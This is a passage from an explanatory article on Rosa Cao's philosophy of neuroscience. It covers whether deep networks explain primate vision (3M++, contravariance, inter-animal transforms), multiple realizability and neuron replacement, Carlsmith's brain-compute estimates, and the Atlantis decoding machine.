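The reply would be worthless if the transform were so flexible that anything could pass. Linear transforms are fairly restrictive, because they can't reproduce a nonlinear relation such as the one between V4 and IT. In recordings, a linear transform maps one monkey's IT onto another's much more closely than it maps V4 onto IT within one monkey. Still, Cao and Yamins allow that a different class of transforms may be the right one. They suspect that the right class is stricter in some brain areas, because a linear transform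 could scramble features that every animal shares, such as the edge-detecting cells of V1, or change how many IT neurons respond to faces.

### A network that passes and one that fails

Their main example of success is a network with about as many layers as the visual pathway has areas. Its builders train it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without using brain data. Even so, its upper layers predict IT best and its middle layers predict V4 best. Its lower layers match V1 and develop filters much like the edge detectors that physiologists had found there decades earlier. The network's mistakes also resemble those of people and monkeys. An idealized model that is given every object's category, but can't compute it from an image, predicts IT less well, so correct categories alone don't explain the match.

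As an example of a network that fails to explain what it models, Cao and Yamins chose a seven-layer network that David Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate a detailed biophysical simulation of a single pyramidal neuron. It predicts the simulated cell's output well, even for new inputs. But its seven layers don't correspond to seven parts of the cell, and its units don't correspond to ion channels or molecules. The two match only if each is treated as a single box, and a model that abstract can no longer be run. Cao and Yamins agree that this network is mere curve-fitting, though useful for analyzing data.

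According to the 2021 preprint, the successful kind of network explained about 50 percent of the variance in IT responses, or a correlation of about 0.7. Cao and Yamins corrected this for the differences between animals. They took the correlation between two animals to be about 0.8, based on a personal communication, and arrived at about 87 percent. This correction looks too generous, because dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives a correlation of about 0.88, which is roughly 77 percent of the variance. Both figures describe networks from the 2010s and are now mainly of historical interest.

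The match was incomplete on either figure, and Cao and Yamins wrote that a model would have to close the gap to satisfy 3M++ fully. They expected this to require feedback connections, which the visual pathway has and these networks lack.

A later experiment challenges the correspondence between network layers and brain areas. In a 2022 study that Colaço and colleagues cite, Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity into a network and checked whether the network could still categorize images. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when they mapped it to a high layer. If each layer corresponded to one area, activity from an early area should have worked in an early layer.

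### Explanation without a simple algorithm

The vision scientist David Marr separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Cao and Yamins think that the brain may not have an algorithm with understandable steps, such as finding edges, joining them into shapes and comparing the shapes with memory, though many people would expect an explanation of vision to include one. Evolution and learning shape a system through many small changes, and the result is likely to be complicated. In their view, the mechanism produces the behavior without steps that have a clear psychological meaning, and "we cannot expect anything like Marr's algorithmic level to show up".

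This last claim is stronger than their evidence. Simple formulas worked reasonably well for V1, and by about 2010 researchers had failed to extend them to the higher areas. That failure is a reason to look for other kinds of explanation, but it doesn't show that no simple formulas exist for those areas.

In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins propose instead to explain why the brain is built as it is. They begin with 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low. The network developed filters resembling V1's edge detectors without anyone building them in, which suggests that V1 has such cells because they encode natural scenes efficiently.

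Networks trained to recognize objects predict V1 better than networks like Olshausen and Field's. Cao and Yamins infer that V1 is better understood as the front end of a system that has to recognize objects. With this approach, a scientist who can't follow every step in a network can still learn which task and architecture produced it.

### The contravariance principle

Explaining a brain area by its task works only if there are few ways to do the task. If a thousand very different networks could recognize objects, the task wouldn't explain why the brain uses one design and not another. Cao and Yamins therefore proposed the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it and the more alike those systems are.

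They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. For example, they compare sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a gray background. Many kinds of network can tell the shapes apart, so finding one that does reveals little about the brain. They therefore advise against the common practice in neuroscience of studying the simplest version of a task first, and recommend starting with a difficult, realistic one.

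The definition guarantees that the systems that solve A are a subset of those that solve B, but not that they are alike. Suppose ten systems solve the easy task. Eight are nearly identical, and the other two are unlike any of the rest. If only those two and one of the eight also solve the hard task, the three have little in common. The average difference between systems can grow as the set shrinks, even though the largest difference between any two can't.

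Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but this is true only of the claim about the number of systems. It doesn't follow that the remaining systems resemble each other, and whether they do may differ from task to task. Cao and Yamins are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call their strategy a heuristic and deny that every task has a unique solution. They also point out that a species may keep a structure because its ancestors had it, even if other structures could do the task.

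For vision, they have a better argument than the tautology. They write that it would be a remarkable coincidence if networks trained only on labeled photographs predicted the responses of monkey neurons without sharing important features with the monkey's brain. The argument depends on those responses being hard to predict, and they cite several controls that did worse: untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers of the trained network, and neurons from other brain areas. These results make a lucky match unlikely, but they don't identify what the network and the brain have in common. It could be their solution to the task or something more general about how natural images are structured.

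### A proof for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi, without Cao, have since tried to make the principle exact in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). They compare two networks with similar architectures and distinguish two ways their layers can match. In weak alignment, a linear transform, plus a constant for each unit, turns the activity of one layer into that of the other. In strong alignment, the layers' axes, meaning the activities of their individual units, match one for one, apart from differences in scale.

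They prove that weak alignment can force strong alignment. Suppose that two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two successive layers, and that one has a unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. If the unit matters for the task, its threshold puts a kink in the next layer's responses that the linear transform can't remove. The next layers can be weakly aligned only if the other network has a unit with its kink in the same place, so every unit that the task uses in this way must have a counterpart in the other network.

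The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of axes that match:

share of matching axes ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the first network's layer, and m is the fewest units in that layer that a network of the same general architecture can use and still solve the task to the required accuracy. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80 percent of the layer's axes must match. If the task requires only 20, only 20 percent are guaranteed to match. So m measures the task's difficulty, and it is more useful than the 2021 definition, which can rank two tasks only if solving one guarantees solving the other.

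The result depends heavily on the assumption that the networks are already linearly similar at two layers, which is much of what the contravariance principle was supposed to explain. Yamins and Nayebi partly address this with a second set of theorems, which show that for minimal networks that solve a hard enough task, linear similarity at the last layer alone implies linear similarity at all the earlier ones. They also prove approximate versions, since real networks never match exactly.

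They conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable". That follows only if the brain is close to a minimal network with a similar layout, which nobody has shown. If a brain area has many more neurons than the task needs, d is large and the guarantee is weak.

### The inter-animal transform class

3M++ requires scientists to know which class of transforms relates one animal's brain to another's, and in 2021 it was only a working assumption that this class was linear. Cao worked with Yamins's laboratory to try to identify the right class through measurement. An early paper from this collaboration, *Modelling inter-animal variability* by Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), used differences between artificial networks as a stand-in for differences between animals.

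The fullest study so far is *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025). They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's functions. They did not search all possible sets but compared several existing and new methods, including these:

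- Soft matching pairs individual units as closely as it can, even when the two populations differ in size.
- Ridge regression fits the linear formula above while discouraging large weights.
- The zippering transform undoes each unit's nonlinear rule, applies a linear transform and then applies the rule again.
- A seven-layer network can learn far more complicated relations between two sets of responses.

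A good method should predict an area's responses in one subject from the same area's responses in another. It should also be specific, rating the same area as similar across subjects and different areas as dissimilar. Thobani and colleagues scored specificity as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. A perfect score is 1. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6.

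They first tested the methods on a simulated population, copies of one network trained from different random starting points, using the copies' responses to 10,000 images. Zippering predicted responses substantially better than ridge regression. The seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns, predicted them only slightly better than zippering and was worse at telling layers apart. Soft matching did worse than ridge regression at both predicting responses and telling layers apart.

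The methods ranked in much the same order on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that watched 118 visual stimuli. Soft matching predicted worst, ridge regression did better and zippering did best, although the small number of stimuli limited all the scores. In human fMRI data covering seven visual areas and 1,000 images, zippering had no clear advantage and ridge regression was the best candidate. Thobani and colleagues suspect that fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect of each neuron's nonlinear rule.

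These results count against the common assumption that stricter matching identifies mechanisms better. Soft matching was so strict that it often failed to identify the same brain area in two subjects. The results also suggest that the linear formula from 2021 needs revising for firing rates. Cao and Yamins had allowed for this kind of revision.

Thobani and colleagues also argue that researchers should map in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model, as they would when comparing two animals. A network can have every feature needed to predict a brain area and also many that the area lacks, and only mapping from brain to model reveals the extra ones. When they tested models of human vision in both directions, networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as the cortex does, matched the brain better than other networks. Mapping only from model to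 brain had shown little difference between them.

The study doesn't establish that any of these methods is the true inter-animal transform class, because a stricter method that nobody has tried might predict equally well. Thobani and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with different starting points may not vary the way animals do.

### Do the best predictors resemble brains?

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 image and video models against fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. Its benchmark, the NeuroAI Turing Test, is similar to Cao and Yamins's and was proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025). A model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as one person's brain resembles another's. When resemblance was measured by linear prediction, the best models reached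 or exceeded this level in almost every visual area. But models with very different designs and training did about equally well, so the scores gave little indication of which was most like the brain.

Höfling and colleagues then compared each visual area in one person with every visual area in another person, which gave each area a characteristic profile of stronger and weaker matches. The profiles were highly consistent from person to person. None of the models reproduced them as well as another person's brain did, and the models with the highest ordinary scores often had poor profiles. Some models matched V1 and the higher areas about equally well, which a good model of V1 should not do.

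This is a serious problem for anyone who treats accurate prediction as proof of a shared mechanism. It is less of a problem for 3M++, which already requires the model's organization to correspond to the brain's, but it makes it harder to claim that today's best predictors meet that standard. The study also has limits. Its main analysis compared patterns of similarity among the clips and did not use an inter-animal transform. Its linear predictions ran only from model to brain, so they could not detect the extra features that Thobani and colleagues had warned about.

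Höfling and colleagues also question what contravariance explains. They cite recent work by Linsley and colleagues in which better performance on visual tasks no longer brings a better match to the brain. They suggest that earlier matches may have come from regularities in natural images, which any good visual system would pick up, rather than from a shared way of solving the task. Yamins and Nayebi, by contrast, point to a general trend in vision, hearing and language: networks that perform better tend to match brains better. Both could be right if the trend held for weaker networks but not for the strongest.

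Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, one of the two philosophers behind 3M, argue that the question of whether networks explain vision is too vague to answer and needs to be narrowed. A network might capture the order of the brain's processing stages but be wrong about how the brain learns. They also find it "far from obvious" how Cao and Yamins's abstract mapping between network and brain works. Mazviita Chirimuuta's doubts are more fundamental. According to the review *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, she regards rival frameworks in neuroscience as different simplifications, none intrinsically more realistic than the others.

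Cao and Yamins are more optimistic, and hold that models satisfying 3M++ capture real causal patterns. Most of the evidence described here comes from comparing how brains and networks respond to pictures or clips, which is indirect evidence about causes. A more direct test would be to disturb one part of the brain and the corresponding part of the network, and see whether the same abilities suffer.

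## Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Under 3M++, an artificial network with no living cells could explain how a brain recognizes objects. Whether something without living cells could have a mind is a further question. Many philosophers think it could because they accept functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape. The same mental state could then occur in physically different systems, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* mentions silicon androids and Martians with green slime in their skulls among the creatures that seem able to feel pain.

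In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If a person and an octopus can both be in pain although their brains differ, pain can't be one kind of brain state. The argument also gave philosophers a reason to ignore neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, their indifference to the details of the brain became "principled" in the 1970s, as functionalism spread.

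Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some mental states have different physical bases in different creatures. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, treats this as an empirical hypothesis and argues that neuroscience has made it look much less likely.

### Replacing a neuron

A familiar thought experiment makes the bet look safe. Imagine that a surgeon replaces the cells of your brain one at a time with computer chips, each programmed to give the same output as the old cell for any input. Zenon Pylyshyn, who described a version of this in 1980, thought you would in all likelihood keep speaking just as you do now. This is easy to believe if a neuron only adds up its inputs and then fires or stays silent. Cao asked what else the chip would have to do:

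- It would have to work at the right speed, because many mental states depend on timing, both relative to other processes and relative to events outside.
- It would have to change itself as the neuron does. Cao counts internal changes as part of a neuron's output, since they alter how it will respond later.
- It would have to send and detect chemicals that don't stay within a synapse, such as nitric oxide.
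- It would have to exchange signals with astrocytes, which in fruit flies directly control some behavior. Cao also cites the hemo-neural hypothesis here, as a reason to include blood flow.

The right unit to replace may be smaller than a whole neuron. A single dendrite, one of the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can produce local spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the rest of the cell.

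Cao's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parts of a mind are defined by their causal roles in the whole system.
2. The more roles a part has, the fewer materials can fill all of them.
3. The parts of a brain have many roles besides passing on spikes.
4. As Cao had already suggested in the MIT thesis, evolution built the brain's signaling on top of its metabolism, so these roles are very hard to separate.
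5. Therefore far fewer physical systems could have minds like ours than Putnam supposed.

The usual examples of multiple realizability have a single function. A mousetrap can be wood, steel or plastic because it only has to catch mice. ATP has more than one function. It carries energy inside cells, and neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal, along with adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. A chip that ran on electricity wouldn't need ATP for power, but it would still have to release and detect ATP. Neurons respond to a similar molecule, guanosine, but Cao points out that its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's. Dopamine, too, has several roles, in learning from reward, cognitive control and regulating blood flow.

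These particular chemicals are most clearly necessary while some of the chip's neighbors are still living cells. Once the surgeon had replaced everything, a different signal could take the place of nitric oxide if it spread in the same way and affected the same processes. The argument against a wholly artificial brain therefore depends on the claim that no other materials could reproduce all these interactions together. Cao gives good reasons to think that reproducing them would be difficult, but listing the brain's chemical functions doesn't show that only the brain's own chemistry can perform them.

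### What kind of impossibility?

Cao's claim is about what the laws of nature allow, which makes it stronger than a claim about what engineers can build today and weaker than a claim that a silicon mind is a contradiction. Cao accepts that someone who only wants to analyze what words like "pain" mean can perhaps leave natural law aside. But a thought experiment that ignores chemistry can't show that something could really exist. For example, probably no collection of green materials would work exactly as a brain does, even though a green brain sounds possible because color isn't one of the brain's functions.

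The same applies to computer simulation. In theory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes enormous computing resources, and that some larger simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available.

Cao doesn't reject functionalism. An identity theorist says a mind needs a brain because mental states are brain states, whereas Cao says it may need something very like a brain because little else could perform the same functions. The two could agree on which creatures have minds and disagree about why. One drawback of her view is that psychologists can no longer assume their field is independent of neuroscience, but Cao thinks it was a mistake to assume this without empirical evidence anyway.

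Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, also drew a stronger conclusion against substrate independence, based on the energy that information processing needs. Parra (2025), in *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, describes the replacement argument as a former reason for caring about digital consciousness and says many people still rely on it.

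### Would a coarser description be enough?

A functionalist can reply that the chip doesn't have to copy everything a neuron does, only what matters to thought. Adenosine helps make us sleepy, for instance, but a mind that never got sleepy would still be a mind. Mazviita Chirimuuta offers a version of this reply that Cao quotes at length. Living tissue keeps its functions stable while its parts constantly change, so the patterns that matter may appear only at a level above single cells, much as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it moves. David Chalmers adds that neurons are noisy, so a replacement that stays within a neuron's normal range of variation should work as well as the neuron did.

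There is some evidence for this. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes a study that simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from a crustacean's nervous system. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties behaved in much the same way. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models can't reproduce. And because the study only varied the settings of model neurons, it doesn't show that a circuit can work in a different material.

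Cao agrees that a coarser description would be valuable but doubts that one exists for a whole mind. Cao also draws on William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's argument that philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. If we describe pain coarsely enough that a person and an octopus can share it, then their brains, described just as coarsely, also have a lot in common. A finer description shows differences in both their brains and their pains. This weakens Putnam's comparison between species. The argument is less effective against a comparison between brains and computers, because a computer might share a coarse functional description with a brain without resembling it physically at all.

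For narrow abilities, Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic", because these depend on fewer of the brain's functions. Cao cites artificial networks for vision, hearing and language as fairly successful examples. The 2022 paper is consistent with Cao's work with Yamins because a network can share the brain's way of recognizing objects without sharing the rest of its mental life.

Success at a much wider range of tasks would not refute Cao either. People sometimes argue that problem solving must be multiply realizable because the same answer can be spoken or shown on a screen. Cao replies that this confuses the output with the process. We accept a chess move in any form because we can translate it, but we cannot infer from this whether two players arrived at it in the same way.

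The functionalist's reply therefore works for any mental state that depends on only a few of the brain's functions, but it is hard to know which states those are. Neuroscientists can show that adenosine affects thinking, but not whether a state unaffected by adenosine would still be the same kind of state.

### The cost of simulating the brain

Carlsmith had interviewed Cao for his report on how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at cognitive tasks. He wrote it for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, which published notes from the interview as *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). According to the notes, Cao did not think the brain's computations had one privileged description. Many models could reproduce different parts of the brain's behavior to different degrees of accuracy. To decide which biological details a model needs, a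 researcher first has to specify which inputs and outputs matter and how the system must produce the outputs.

Cao also contrasted brains with digital computers. A computer's designers care only whether the voltage in a transistor is above or below a threshold, and they shield it from other physical disturbances. The brain uses its chemistry to compute efficiently instead of shielding its processes from it. Its proteins interact without any extra effort, while a computer has to do a lot of computation to calculate those interactions.

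Cao didn't conclude from this that matching the brain must take a lot of resources. A model containing only the dynamics that matter for a set of tasks might need few resources to run. But nobody has a principled way to find those dynamics, and Cao thought this made it hard to have reliable intuitions about how many resources would be needed.

Carlsmith's main estimate starts with signals at synapses. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each spike that arrives:

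- low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second
- high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. He also cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹.

Carlsmith cited Cao's point about chemistry as one of several reasons his range might be too low. It was also one of his reasons for giving about a 5 percent chance that one type of model, with a unit for every neuron and synapse, would need more than 10²¹. He gave little weight to Moore and Cao's work on blood flow, because blood flow acts on whole groups of cells at once and his impression was that most experts didn't think it had a central role in processing information.

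He also had a good reason not to treat the computation needed to simulate a system as a measure of how much the system itself computes. One graphics chip of the time had about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ran at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times more than the roughly 10¹⁴ it actually performs. We could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way if much of its chemistry has no effect on the task.

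Carlsmith's estimate can't settle the dispute about multiple realizability. He asked only whether a computer could produce the right outputs, and he explicitly set consciousness aside. In her 2022 paper, Cao asks whether a different physical system could have the same internal organization.

### The Atlantis machine

The 2022 paper also sets consciousness aside. Chalmers had used gradual neuron replacement to argue that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious brain is conscious too. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument is meant to show that the laws of nature don't allow a conscious being to have a functional duplicate without experience. Cao's claims about the brain are compatible with Chalmers's principle. But if a computer can't have the brain's organization, the principle doesn't imply that the computer is conscious.

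Cao addressed consciousness directly in *Neural decoding, the Atlantis machine, and zombies* (Warren and Cao, 2023), written with Jared Warren, another Stanford philosopher. The paper starts from neural decoding, in which researchers use patterns of brain activity to work out what a person is experiencing. Existing decoders have many limitations, but they already reveal more about supposedly private experience than philosophers had expected. Warren and Cao imagine a super-decoder, the Atlantis machine, and argue that, on plausible assumptions, someone could one day build it.

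They use the machine to argue against "robust" notions of consciousness, which lead to puzzles such as the possibility of philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to people but with no experience. Warren and Cao argue that robust notions don't help describe or explain anything, and that more modest concepts of consciousness are enough. They distinguish their position from illusionism, the view that conscious experience as philosophers usually conceive of it is an illusion.

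A defender of robust consciousness could accept that the machine is possible and still reject the conclusion. Chalmers thinks that natural laws connect physical organization to experience. If he is right, a decoder could use those laws to read experiences perfectly, and experience could still be something more than brain activity. The machine would also give the same readings for a person and that person's zombie twin, because it reads only their brains, which are identical. Warren and Cao can take this as a reason to stop supposing that the twins differ, while their opponent will say that the machine fails to detect the difference. They disagree about whether each of us knows something about our own experience that no decoder could capture, and building the machine would not settle that.

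The machine also might not work for every kind of mind. Researchers check today's decoders against what people saw or say they experienced. For an animal or machine that can't report its experiences, they would need some other way to know whether the decoder was right.

### Agency and artificial minds

Cao now studies systems much simpler than the human brain. According to WashU, Cao is trying to identify the conditions and mechanisms for minimal agency (agency is roughly the capacity to act on one's own behalf), for example in simple organisms, and to compare them with what engineers might build into artificial systems. Stanford's list of Cao's publications, which runs to 2025, doesn't include a paper that sets out these conditions.

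Cao gave an example in the 2019 conversation with Open Philanthropy that may help explain why the comparison is difficult, although the conversation wasn't about agency. She described how the bacterium *E. coli*, a single cell, survives in many environments with the help of chemical rhythms that run at different speeds. Researchers had spent a lot of effort and computing power on modeling this behavior but had not yet succeeded. Building an artificial cell had also proved very hard. Scientists basically knew the parts, but the processes in a living cell are in a delicate balance that only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements would achieve. Cao suggested that a simulated brain might face a similar problem if real brains depend on a particular relationship with their environment to stay tuned.

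Cao has written little about current AI systems as possible minds. In the 2022 paper, Cao discusses artificial neural networks only briefly, arguing that their successes underline how closely a system's function constrains its physical form. None of the titles on Stanford's list is about whether today's AI systems understand language or are conscious, and the list includes no published position on AI risk, safety or governance.
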